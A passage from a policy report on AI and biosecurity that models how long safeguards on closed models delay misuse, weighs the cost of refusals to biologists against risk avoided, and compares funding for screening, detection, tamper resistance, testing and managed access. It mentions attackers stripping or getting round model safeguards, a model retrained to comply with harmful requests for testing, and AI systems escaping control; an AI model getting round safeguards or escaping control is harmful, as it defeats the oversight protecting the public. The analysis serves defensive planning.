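Supporters of limited restriction can reply that a temporary, narrow measure avoids many of these drawbacks. A legislature could require developers to wait six months before releasing the weights of any model that passed a specified threshold in biological tests, and the law could expire unless legislators renewed it. Such a law would rest on test results, go through normal lawmaking and need enforcing only for a short time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that modest measures, such as voluntary testing before release, could give defenders more time, and they ask supporters of restriction to specify where they would stop. A fixed delay with an expiry date sets such a limit, though legislators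 might keep renewing it.

The harder problem is that an American waiting period would not bind Chinese companies, which have released many of the leading open-weight models of 2026. American developers and their users would bear the full burden of the delay, but it would lengthen the window only if the first dangerous open-weight model would otherwise have been American. A similar rule in China, or a shared agreement, would make the delay much more useful. *Beyond the Binary* proposes common standards under which developers could release a model's weights only after showing that they had dealt with the risks. These standards would leave most models unaffected. No such international standard existed when the paper appeared in July 2025.

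### False reassurance

Safeguards could also lead ministers to believe that AI companies have dealt with biological misuse. Ministers may then feel less pressure to buy masks or pass a screening law. In the imaginary timeline, a safeguard that added six months to the window but also delayed the defence by six months would not shorten the public's full exposure.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar worry. They warn that if governments rely mainly on keeping AI away from attackers and don't invest in resilience, the damage will be worse "when the dam eventually breaks". But they blame the lack of investment on how the American government works. Building defences requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which the government does badly, whereas a president can restrict a company alone. If they are right, weakening the safeguards would not by itself lead to more investment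 in defences.

History gives their explanation some support. The American stockpile was already far short of masks in early 2020, long before an AI company could have reassured anyone about biological misuse. The cancellation of mRNA vaccine projects in 2025 coincided with AI developers strengthening their safeguards, but it is weak evidence of complacency because mRNA vaccines were already politically controversial for reasons unrelated to AI.

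Safeguards can also draw attention to the danger. Anthropic publicly explained that it had blocked Fable's biology answers because the model could significantly help an attacker. Greenblatt wrote his essay after a similar announcement about Claude Opus 4. The heads of several companies that put safeguards on their models also signed the June 2026 letter in favour of mandatory synthesis screening. Signing required little of them, since DNA sellers would do most of the work, but it suggests that a company can promote both safeguards and other defences.

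We can learn little from these cases about how officials divide their attention and money. A survey experiment could test this directly and cheaply. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of legislative staff about developers' safeguards, then ask the whole group how much they would spend on screening and early detection. If the staff who had heard about the safeguards chose to spend less, false reassurance would be a measurable downside of using safeguards to buy time.

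## When is the extra time worth paying for?

Extra time comes with refused requests, excluded laboratories and withheld models, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids enough harm to justify them. Few published sources estimate how much time would be enough. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, for example, supposes that defenders need three years but leaves the question open. The simple calculation below is original to this report. It uses four numbers, and a reader who disagrees with one of them can substitute another.

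### A formula for the risk avoided

Let h be the excess risk per year when anyone can use a dangerous capability freely, and let s be the share of that risk that safeguards remove during the window. Let L be the length of the window in years and D the readiness time, both measured from the day the capability first appears in a closed model.

If nobody guarded the closed model, the public would face h every year until the defence was ready, a total of h × D. With safeguards, it faces only (1 − s) × h a year during the window, then the full h until the defence is ready. As long as L is shorter than D, the difference is

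risk avoided = s × h × L

and the share of the total that safeguards avoid is s × L ÷ D.

Suppose h is 1.2 percentage points a year, the high estimate of excess risk. Suppose also that safeguards remove 80% of that risk, which is more than today's probably do, and that they do so for four months, the lead over open-weight models that SecureBio reports. The defence takes three years to build, about as long as a national early-detection system might need. Without safeguards, the public would face 3.6 points of excess risk over those three years. Safeguards would remove 0.32 points, or about 9% of the total.

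| Case | h (points a year) | s | L | Total over three years without safeguards | Risk avoided | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 months | 3.6 points | 0.32 points | 9% |
| Lower excess risk | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 months | 1.2 points | 0.11 points | 9% |
| Longer window | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 year | 3.6 points | 0.96 points | 27% |
| Planning figures from earlier sections | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 months | 1.5 points | 0.10 points | 7% |

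If the excess risk is lower, the window avoids fewer points of risk but the same share of the total risk, because the total falls in proportion. A longer window raises both. Under the planning figures, the window avoids about 1,200 expected deaths, but more than nine-tenths of the risk remains.

If the defence in the worked example took two years instead of three, the public would avoid a year at full risk, which is worth 1.2 points, nearly four times as much as the window. In general, taking a month off the readiness time avoids h ÷ 12, while adding a month to the window avoids only s × h ÷ 12. Having the defence ready a month sooner is therefore worth as much as adding 1.25 months to the window if safeguards remove 80% of the risk, and 2.5 months if they remove 40%. The formula doesn't show which is cheaper to obtain.

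Adding up yearly risks is an approximation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about losing control of AI, gives the exact rule: a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that the catastrophe happens. Under this rule, the 3.6 points become 3.54%, so addition is accurate enough for biological risks of this size. It would give far too high a figure for the paper's own example, a 75% chance of catastrophe, where the hazards add up to 139 points.

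### The price per year

Safeguards on closed models are a burden only while they are in force, so both the burden and the benefit grow with the length of the window. We should therefore expect little benefit from safeguards when the window is short, but that isn't a reason to do without them.

On the planning figures, safeguards avoid 2,400 expected deaths for each year they hold. If avoiding a death is worth between $1 million and $10 million, the benefit is $2.4–24 billion a year. The rough estimate of what refusals cost biologists was $290 million a year, at most about an eighth of the benefit. The two would be equal if the excess risk were 0.06 points a year at $1 million per death, or 0.006 points at $10 million. Someone who accepts the low estimate of excess risk, 0.04 points, and values avoiding a death at $1 million could therefore reasonably think that safeguards cost slightly too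 much. To reach the same conclusion from the middle estimate, they would need to believe that refusals do far more damage than lost working hours, for example by delaying treatments.

This comparison doesn't apply to withholding an open-weight model, because far more people would lose out. The comparison also counts every attempt that safeguards block as one that never happens.

### Postponing harm or preventing it

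*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes state hazard, which builds up each month the world has a model of a given capability, from step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. The paper applies both to AI systems that escape control, but biological misuse resembles state hazard, because each month that people can use the capability without a defence in place adds some risk. Delaying access to the capability reduces the number of those months only if the defence still arrives on the same date.

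In the worked example, the window shortens the period of full exposure, which runs from month 4 to month 36 instead of starting at month 0. If nobody ever builds the defence, so that D is infinite, the chance of an eventual epidemic approaches certainty with or without safeguards. The window then only delays the first epidemic, by s × L on average, or a little over three months. That delay is still worth having, because it gives everyone who would have died a few more months of life.

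How much a window prevents also depends on what blocked attackers do next. In the formula they give up. Suppose instead that a share p of them wait until the window closes and then try again. If the defence isn't ready by that date, the risk avoided is

(1 − p) × s × h × L

If half of the blocked attackers wait, the 0.32 points in the worked example fall to 0.16. If all of them wait, the window prevents nothing unless the defence is working when it closes. A window that lasts slightly longer than the readiness time can therefore prevent much more than one that ends slightly before it. If some attackers give up, the window prevents some attacks even when the exposure never ends, but those attacks become an ever smaller share of the total.

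The formula gives no value to extra time once the defence works. If the defence takes three years to be ready, a ten-year window avoids 2.88 points, the same as a three-year window. That is too strict if nobody knows when the defence will be ready. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to expand a risky technology, models the technology as changing from bad to good at some rate while society waits. A similar rate can replace the fixed date here. If the defence has a constant chance of arriving each month and takes three years on average, extending the window from three years to six avoids another 0.67 points. The extra time helps protect against delays like that of the American screening policy.

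### What a useful window needs

The risk avoided is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. The first factor to check is h, because delaying access to a capability is useful only if that capability matters. Restricting access to the abilities of the models in Active Site's 2025 trial now has little benefit, so the case for safeguards in late 2026 depends on what newer models can do.

Safeguards also have to hold against the attackers who account for most of the risk, or s will be small. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A state or a rich criminal group might steal a model, copy its skills through distillation or buy access through an intermediary, but many defenders can do none of these. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding a model can leave defenders further behind.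 In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43.

His argument is weaker for biology than for hacking. Thousands of organisations have to repair their own software, and a strong model helps them do it, but a country can buy masks or require synthesis screening without one. Most of the added biological risk also seems to come from novices, who are like the "opportunistic" attackers in Commey's analysis. Novices have few other ways to get the capability, so nearly all the benefit they get from it comes from public release.

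Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving defenders a head start before public release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. He tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, and keeping the model closed is best in 18.3%. But in the quarter of combinations with the most opportunistic misuse, keeping it closed is best in 38.2%. These percentages depend heavily on the range of values he allows for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. They suggest, though, that the best policy for biology could differ from the best policy for most other uses of the same model.

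The last requirement concerns timing. Ideally the window ends after defences have begun to work. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this when both sides finish at unpredictable times:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the planned length of the window. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. An unlimited window would do barely better, because attackers usually find a substitute before defenders finish.

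With a defence that takes three years on average and an open-weight model that takes six months, the chance is at most 14%. Even that is too high, because the formula allows a small chance that the defence is finished in the first week, while a vaccine factory or a national monitoring system has a minimum building time. Anthropic raised a similar worry in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, saying that a capable model might speed up an attack, while defence would take years in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest here, but the readiness times estimated earlier support its view. It also says that testing should settle the matter.

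A window that ends before defences are ready is still useful if it shortens the unprotected period. That requires defenders to keep working at the same speed during the window.

### Changing the assumptions

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that new generations of models keep improving on its biological tests, so h is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose that the risk from the newest closed models starts at zero and rises by 0.4 points a year, reaching 1.2 after three years, and that open-weight models stay four months behind throughout. Without safeguards, the total over three years is 1.8 points. Safeguards that remove 80% of the risk avoid 0.30 points, or 17%, nearly twice the share in the worked example. The share is higher because each new capability has its own window before open-weight models catch up, so safeguards keep helping for all three years. The later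 windows also cover more dangerous abilities. This benefit depends on developers guarding each new model as well as the first.

An attacker who starts when the window closes may need months or years to prepare. If preparation takes a year, the defence has until a year after the window closes to be ready. In the worked example, only attacks that begin in the first two years would succeed before the defence arrives. The total falls to 2.4 points, and the 0.32 points that the window avoids become 13% of that total.

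How much the extra time helps depends on when the defence acts. Masks and vaccines act after a release, so they benefit from the attacker's whole preparation time. Screening benefits only from the time before the attacker orders materials. The gain disappears if attackers make their other preparations while they wait for a downloadable model.

If the defence removes only 70% of the excess risk, rather than all of it, getting it a year sooner avoids 0.84 points instead of 1.2. Time beyond D also gains some value, because safeguards can still act on the remaining 30%. On the worked figures, each further year of window would avoid 0.29 points. That is probably too high if the defence is screening, because safeguards and screening both work best against novices. The attackers who get past screening are therefore largely the ones safeguards stop least often.

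**Late warnings.** Both L and D start when the capability first appears, which assumes that defenders learn of it and begin work at once. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) instead argues that society's defences depend on the time between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it. A developer that tests a model privately for four months and reports the result only on release day leaves defenders four months less to prepare.

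In the worst case, the government acts only once the dangerous model is downloadable. If the defence takes three years from that day, the public is fully exposed for three years, however long the window lasted. A longer window then raises the total slightly, from 3.6 points to 3.68 in the worked example, because some attackers get past the safeguards during the window. If an early forecast lets defenders begin a year before the capability appears, as Toner recommends, the readiness time falls from three years to two and the public avoids 1.2 points.

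**Safeguards that slow defence.** If safeguards delay the defence by x years, the net benefit is h × (s × L − x). In the worked example, a delay of 3.2 months cancels the benefit. On the planning figures, 2.4 months is enough, and a delay that short could easily go unnoticed because it is only about 7% of a three-year project.

Makers of masks and air filters have little need for an AI model that answers questions about viruses, but vaccine designers and developers of screening software have much more. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, acknowledges that people build defences by working with capable models, but that wider access also lets more people misuse them. It proposes giving vetted defenders access first, including the ability to retrain a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor use and withdraw access.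 This form of managed access would reduce x without opening the model to everyone.

A broader version of this objection comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress raises the risk per year but shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. They conclude that speeding up every sector equally tends to reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, unless policy fails badly enough. By the same reasoning, slowing every sector equally would tend to increase that chance. But safeguards don't slow every sector equally. They are meant to delay attackers while defenders carry on, so the objection is strongest where they delay defenders too, as when filters block a vaccine researcher's requests.

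### How much resilience does a release require?

The formula calculates what a delay is worth for a given capability. A related question for a company about to publish a model's weights is whether society is ready for them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the policy organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published in November.

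The framework considers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and society's resilience, which is how well it can withstand and recover from the harm. Mandatory screening of DNA orders is one of the framework's examples of resilience. The first three factors together determine the exposure a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the exposure is greater than society can absorb. The same model may therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable a few years later.

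Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a release reaches every kind of user at once. Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do, even if the released version refuses to help.

The framework has no formula or numerical threshold, but the quantities in this section give a rough one. If defences remove a share r of the excess risk h, the risk that remains after release is (1 − r) × h. Suppose a government will tolerate 0.1 points a year, a figure invented for illustration. Developers could then release a capability with an excess risk of 0.5 points once defences remove 80% of it. If the excess risk were 1.2 points, defences would have to remove about 92%. Choosing a real tolerance would be a political decision.

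A developer that followed such a rule would hold the weights back until defences were ready, so L would be at least as long as D and even patient attackers would fail. A resilience threshold also lets a developer explain what would have to change before release.

The rule is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure resilience, and Thinking Machines lists this among the questions it hasn't answered. It is also unclear whose resilience counts, since people anywhere can download the weights and an epidemic can spread from a badly prepared country to a well-prepared one.

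Competition creates a further difficulty. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that people can already get easily elsewhere. But developers could in turn release models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, and each developer could argue that its own step was small. Because these increases can add up, developers following the framework are meant to review the total from time to time. However, the framework is voluntary, and one of the two organisations behind it earns its income from the models the framework would restrict.

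In August 2026 Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access in the meantime. Two weeks is long enough to repair some software. On the planning figures, the same delay for a biological capability would avoid about 0.008 points of risk, or some 90 expected deaths, but would bring no major defence noticeably closer to completion.

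### Three cases

The extra time is clearly worth the cost if a defence is nearly ready. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide novices through making a virus, and every equally capable model has strong safeguards that remove 60% of the risk. An open-weight equivalent is nine months away, and Congress has already passed a screening law that will take effect in a year and stop nearly all of these novices. An attacker who waited for the open-weight model would have only three months before the law took effect. If the excess risk without safeguards is 0.5 points a year, safeguards would avoid 0.225 of the 0.5 points faced before the law takes effect, or about 2,700 expected deaths. At the rate estimated earlier, nine months of refusals would cost biologists about $220 million.

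Holding a model back is clearly not worthwhile if the model adds nothing to what people can already download. Thinking Machines faced this decision with Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. The company tested the model itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained a version to comply with harmful requests. That version gave no new help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. If it was right, L was zero, and a delay would have kept Inkling from users without hindering attackers. The evidence comes mainly from Thinking Machines, which wanted to release the model, though outside testers also found no meaningful added risk.

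It is unclear whether a six-month waiting period for American open-weight models would be worthwhile, because nobody has a good estimate of what six months without one leading open-weight model would cost researchers and businesses. If no other country's developers released an equivalent, the wait would avoid 0.1 points on the planning figures, or 1,200 expected deaths. At $1–10 million per death, that is worth $1.2–12 billion. An even chance that a Chinese company already had an equally capable model available for download would halve the expected benefit.

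The result would also depend on when the six months fell. The wait could stop patient attackers as well as impatient ones if it came just before a major defence was due, but would stop only those who gave up if it came several years too early. A legislature could limit the harm from a mistake by having the wait end automatically as soon as anyone else offered an equally capable model.

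## Where should the next dollar or researcher go?

More money could extend the period in which safeguards are useful, strengthen them during that period, or bring another defence into use sooner. The best option depends on how much risk each would avoid and how much it would cost.

### The price of a month

As before, h is the excess risk per year and s is the share of it that safeguards remove. Let r be the share that a particular defence removes once people are using it. As long as the window closes before the defence is ready, an extra month of window avoids s × h ÷ 12, and having the defence a month sooner avoids r × h ÷ 12. If the month of window costs W dollars and bringing the defence forward by a month costs B dollars, the window is the better buy when

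W ÷ B < s ÷ r

The excess risk cancels out because it multiplies both sides. Two funders who disagree about how much risk AI adds but agree on the other numbers should therefore split a given budget the same way, though they will disagree about how large the budget should be.

Nobody seems to have published either price, so the ones here are invented. Suppose adding a month to the window costs $30 million (W) and bringing mandatory synthesis screening forward by a month costs $20 million (B). Safeguards remove 40% of the excess risk and screening removes 50%. On the middle estimate of excess risk, 0.5 percentage points or 6,000 expected deaths a year, the extra month of window avoids 200 deaths at $150,000 each. The extra month of screening avoids 250 at $80,000 each, so screening is the better buy. Safeguards become the better buy if W ÷ B falls below 0.8, which here means that a month of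 window costs less than $16 million.

| Assumption | Price ratio at which the choice flips | Most that a month of window can cost and still be the better buy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards remove 40%, screening 50% | 0.8 | $16 million |
| Safeguards remove 60% | 1.2 | $24 million |
| Half of the blocked attackers wait and try again | 0.4 | $8 million |
| Screening removes only 25% | 1.6 | $32 million |

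At $30 million a month, the window is the better buy only in the last case, where many sellers still fail to screen properly. But if avoiding a death is worth at least $1 million, both are bargains at these prices, so a government could sensibly buy both. The ratio matters mainly to a funder who can afford only one.

The prices apply only to the next month of time gained. A few extra staff might cheaply speed up the testing of screening software, but after that the slowest step may be a vote in Congress, which a grant can't secure. A funder should compare the options again whenever the cheapest opportunities run out.

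Money can also raise s. Suppose $10 million of outside testing led the provider with the weakest safeguards to improve them, so that safeguards removed 50% of the excess risk over a six-month window instead of 40%. That would avoid about 300 expected deaths at $33,000 each, which is cheaper than either purchase above. If the provider had only a one-in-four chance of responding, the cost would rise to $133,000 per expected death avoided, and screening would be cheaper again.

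Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, says researchers often promise that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers want it or already have something better. He wants funders to confirm demand, give users early prototypes and measure whether the tool helps.

### Pledges and spending

Published funding figures are incomplete, and the largest are mostly pledges. In October 2026 the British government announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for an AI biosecurity lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures.

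The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million. Of that, £200 million comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, says this is credits and access to models, not cash. The lab can't use credits to pay for sewage samples or factory equipment, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments as the lab's first tasks. AI should speed up the computing in both, but clinical trials and manufacturing will still take most of the time.

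The biggest philanthropic pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing AI's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how fast it would spend the money. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writes that the foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes and is also finalising over $130 million in resilience grants. These grants cover biosecurity, computer security, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, but he doesn't give biosecurity's share.

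| Source of funds | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | £165 million | Announced in October 2026 | AI Biosecurity Lab, surveillance and countermeasures |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Promised as credits, access and support | Work at the lab |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledge with no timetable when announced | Health research and AI resilience |
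| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Grants close to completion when Zaremba wrote | Four kinds of resilience, including biosecurity |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | Grants announced in two rounds | Community and other non-profit groups, not biosecurity |
| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | Grant awarded | Whether AI test scores predict laboratory ability |

The $50 million is the sum of two rounds, $40.5 million and $9.5 million, reported in OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Of the grants and pledges in the table, only Hewlett's $3.4 million has been awarded and is specifically for AI and biology. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also reports £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute studies many kinds of AI risk.

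AI companies don't publish their budgets for biological safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has indicated that classifiers against bioweapons account for about 5% of the cost of running its models. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion running its models would spend $50 million of it on these classifiers. A charity that gave Anthropic a few million dollars for better classifiers would add little to what the company already has a commercial reason to spend.

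At the other extreme, the international unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*. One more employee would increase its staff by a quarter. But the treaty has no means of enforcement, so a larger unit might do little to reduce the risk.

### What extra money would change

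The table below combines this evidence with the readiness times estimated earlier. Dates without a published target are judgements.

| Option | Who already pays | What extra money would change | When it pays off | Does it still work once capable models are downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model safeguards | AI companies | Outside testing and pressure on the weakest provider | Weeks to months | Only for newer abilities |
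| Tamper resistance | AI companies and research groups | Knowledge of how it scales; filtering by more developers | One to three years | Only in models not yet released |
| Managed access | AI companies | Identity checks that small laboratories can pass | Months to a year | It still helps defenders and restricts newer abilities |
| Policy on open-weight release | Governments and policy institutes | Testing before release and talks with China | One to several years | Only for later models |
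| Synthesis screening | Sellers, governments and some donors | Staff to test screeners; help for sellers abroad | 2027 to 2030 | Yes |
| Detection | Mainly governments | More sites, more sequencing and steadier funding | 2029 to 2030, partly sooner | Yes |
| Protective equipment and air | Governments and building owners | A stockpile of reusable masks; cleaner air in key buildings | Masks 2028 to 2029; air mostly after 2033 | Yes |
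| Medical countermeasures | Governments, drug companies and international funds | Prototype vaccines and trial sites on standby | 2031 to the mid-2030s | Yes |
| Uplift studies | Foundations, AI companies and governments | Repeat trials with newer models | About a year | Yes, as a guide to how urgent the defences are |

Physical defences do best in the last column, but a funder also has to consider how much difference its own contribution would make. A foundation's $10 million would cover only 0.01% of the $100 billion cost of cleaner air in American buildings, but it could pay dozens of people to test screening systems for a year. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends a policy it calls high-return and low-cost, and lists money for NIST first. A staff shortage at NIST could delay the new federal screening rules.

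Governments are better placed than foundations to fund defences that need money every year, but they often cut this funding between emergencies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with money committed for several years, automatic payments in an emergency, and matching grants for states and cities. A foundation might therefore achieve more by helping to design such a fund than by paying for wastewater testing that stops when its grant ends.

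### Is tamper resistance worth pursuing?

Researchers disagree about which options deserve priority, most sharply about tamper resistance. One argument is that it should get low priority unless the cost it imposes on attackers grows faster than model size. Current safeguards cost little to remove. A better method might take two years to develop, and by then cheaper computing and better algorithms would have reduced its advantage. Every leading open-weight developer would then have to adopt it. The companies making training cheaper also have far more money and staff than the groups trying to make safeguards last.

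Those are good reasons not to start a large research programme yet, but weaker reasons to neglect existing filters. Filtering costs a developer little and may still hinder novices. Persuading a developer to filter its next model could therefore be cheap, while inventing a filter that withstands experts could be very expensive. If filtering does scale well, the largest models should get the most attention, since safeguards on small ones will be easy to undo anyway.

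Better safeguards would also make harsher policies less necessary. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) sets out what the American government could do if Chinese open-weight models created an unacceptable biological risk. Three of its four types of measure apply only if the government finds such a risk, for instance after standardised tests. The best outcome, according to the paper, is for open-weight safeguards to become strong enough that those three are unnecessary. Anyone who wants them available should therefore fund the tests first.

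### Physical controls or model controls?

Others would start with physical chokepoints, such as the supply of synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and controlled materials. Controls there work whatever model the attacker has, and they don't give a few companies or governments power over who may use the best AI. If companies use a model themselves but keep it from the public, outsiders have less chance to see what it can do, and society may get less warning of the danger.

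A police case suggests that existing physical controls need more attention. In January 2026, officers and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a man linked to the house had also run an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where investigators had found thousands of vials, some possibly containing pathogens. Officials had known of possible links to Las Vegas since 2023 but found the second site only after a separate tip. Chatbot safeguards would not have found either laboratory. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment among its priorities.

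This argument holds only if making a weapon requires things outsiders can see and takes long enough for someone to intervene. Both conditions seem to hold for the attackers who account for most of the added risk, but neither holds for a state with its own laboratories. Open-weight release is also a special case because nobody can reverse it, so starting with physical controls is compatible with stricter tests before a developer publishes the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

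### How much does misuse through company services matter?

The AI Lab Watch essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* rates misuse through company services as a smaller problem than AI systems that pursue their own goals or the theft of model weights. One reason is that safeguards only matter when attackers can't already get the same help from open-weight, stolen or poorly guarded models. The essay also argues that companies largely know how to prevent this misuse, and that everyone will probably notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, in time for companies to stop offering their models widely as a last resort.

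The last of these reasons is doubtful in biology, where the first misuse that everyone notices could be an epidemic. Companies may know how to guard their models, but not all of them do it well. The first reason is stronger, and it again suggests focusing extra work on the weakest provider.

Whether the money should instead go to preventing theft depends partly on how long the window would last without a theft. If there were a constant 30% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the weights, a six-month window would shrink by about half a month on average, because an open-weight equivalent would usually arrive before the theft. A two-year window would shrink by nearly seven months. On biological grounds alone, security against theft is therefore worth much more when open-weight models are far behind. The essay's case for much stronger security rests mostly on future models that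 could speed up AI research, a danger these calculations don't include.

### Outside testing and managed access

SecureBio recommends building independent testing and managed access before a model crosses a dangerous biological threshold. Its proposal draws on Anthropic's release of Fable, when officials worried that users could get around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut down access worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions, but SecureBio fears a similarly rushed response to a biological risk, because experts find it harder to agree on what counts as dangerous in biology.

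It proposes that the government require independent biological tests of any model it buys, and offer legal protection to developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems found. Standard tests would make results comparable between companies. Unverified users would not have access to a model's advanced biological abilities by default. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would go further by making tests before release compulsory and giving developers with strong audits tax credits and preference in government contracts. Virginia is studying a voluntary version in which expert bodies would certify systems.

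SecureBio performs such tests, so it could benefit from its own advice. But testing is a good use of philanthropic money whichever independent group does it, because companies have an incentive to fund their own safeguards and little incentive to expose flaws in a rival's. An independent tester can compare all of them and publish the results, which is the most direct way to find the weakest.

Unlike testing, managed access by default would shut out some honest scientists. A funder who supports managed access could pay for work that companies neglect, such as a shared system for checking independent researchers. Moulange says defenders need better access than everyone else. He wrote in 2025 that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company.

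### Should funders support every layer?

RAND wants all nine of its measures to work together. Steph Guerra told Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Her colleague Sella Nevo argues in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* for building preventive systems now.

This is good advice for a country, but it doesn't tell an individual funder what to do. If one foundation divides $10 million equally among nine measures, each measure gets about $1.1 million, even if one already has a billion dollars and another has almost nothing. The country's portfolio improves more if each funder looks at what the others have paid for and fills the largest gap. That requires funders to share their plans, including how much of their pledged money they expect to spend and when.

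Layers of defence also overlap, so at any one moment, having one makes the other less valuable. If safeguards remove 40% of the risk and screening independently removes half of whatever is left, together they remove 70%. Screening then adds 30 percentage points, compared with the 50 it would remove alone. If both mainly stop the same novices, the total is lower still.

Over time the opposite can happen, because safeguards can delay attackers until screening is ready to catch them. Suppose the window lasts six months, screening that stops every attack is due after twelve, and everyone the safeguards block tries again when the window closes. Without safeguards, introducing screening six months sooner would avoid 0.25 points of excess risk. With safeguards that remove 40% of the risk during the window, it would avoid 0.35 points, because it would also stop the people who had waited. Speeding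 up screening by a month is therefore most valuable when it closes the gap between the end of the window and the start of screening.

### Choosing work for people

Researchers are harder to move between these options than money. A machine-learning researcher can't readily run a vaccine factory, and a ventilation expert would be little help in training classifiers. Someone deciding where to work should therefore consider comparative advantage, which means comparing what different people would give up by changing jobs.

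In a hypothetical example, a machine-learning researcher could contribute 10 units a year by testing AI safeguards or 6 by improving screening software. A biologist could contribute 2 units by testing safeguards or 5 by improving the software. The machine-learning researcher is better at both jobs, but together they contribute the most, 15 units, when the researcher tests safeguards and the biologist works on screening. If they swapped jobs, the total would be 8, and if both worked on screening, it would be 11.

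People who work on AI could also contribute to defences other than safeguards. Screening software has to recognise AI-designed sequences, early-detection systems have to find an unfamiliar virus among billions of genetic fragments, and investigators need software to determine whether someone engineered a pathogen. All three use skills that machine-learning researchers already have, and all three will remain useful once safeguards no longer delay misuse. Moulange particularly favours tools for tracing pathogens, because they help defenders and give attackers almost nothing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn FELIX, an American intelligence research programme for detecting engineered organisms, into a permanent service.

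A research group can apply the price rule with researcher-years instead of dollars. It should also ask what would happen if it did nothing. If it works on reducing needless refusals, it may produce a method that Anthropic or OpenAI would have developed within months anyway. If it independently compares the leading open-weight models on biological tests, it may be the only group doing so. Paskov and colleagues found that few open-weight developers test their models thoroughly, so plenty of this work is available.

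An individual can make a similar comparison with the person who would otherwise get the job. If a large company's next-best applicant would do the work 90% as well, accepting the job adds only the last 10%, though it also leaves that applicant free to work elsewhere. A small biosecurity organisation might have no other suitable applicant. Scharfman and Strahle believe a shortage of teams to carry out existing measures is already the main constraint, and they expect large amounts of new philanthropic money. They write for BlueDot Impact, which trains people for this field and gives grants to founders, so they have an interest in that conclusion. If they are right, however, a funder should spend some of its money on training and hiring before trying to expand every programme.

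### Studies that could change the decision

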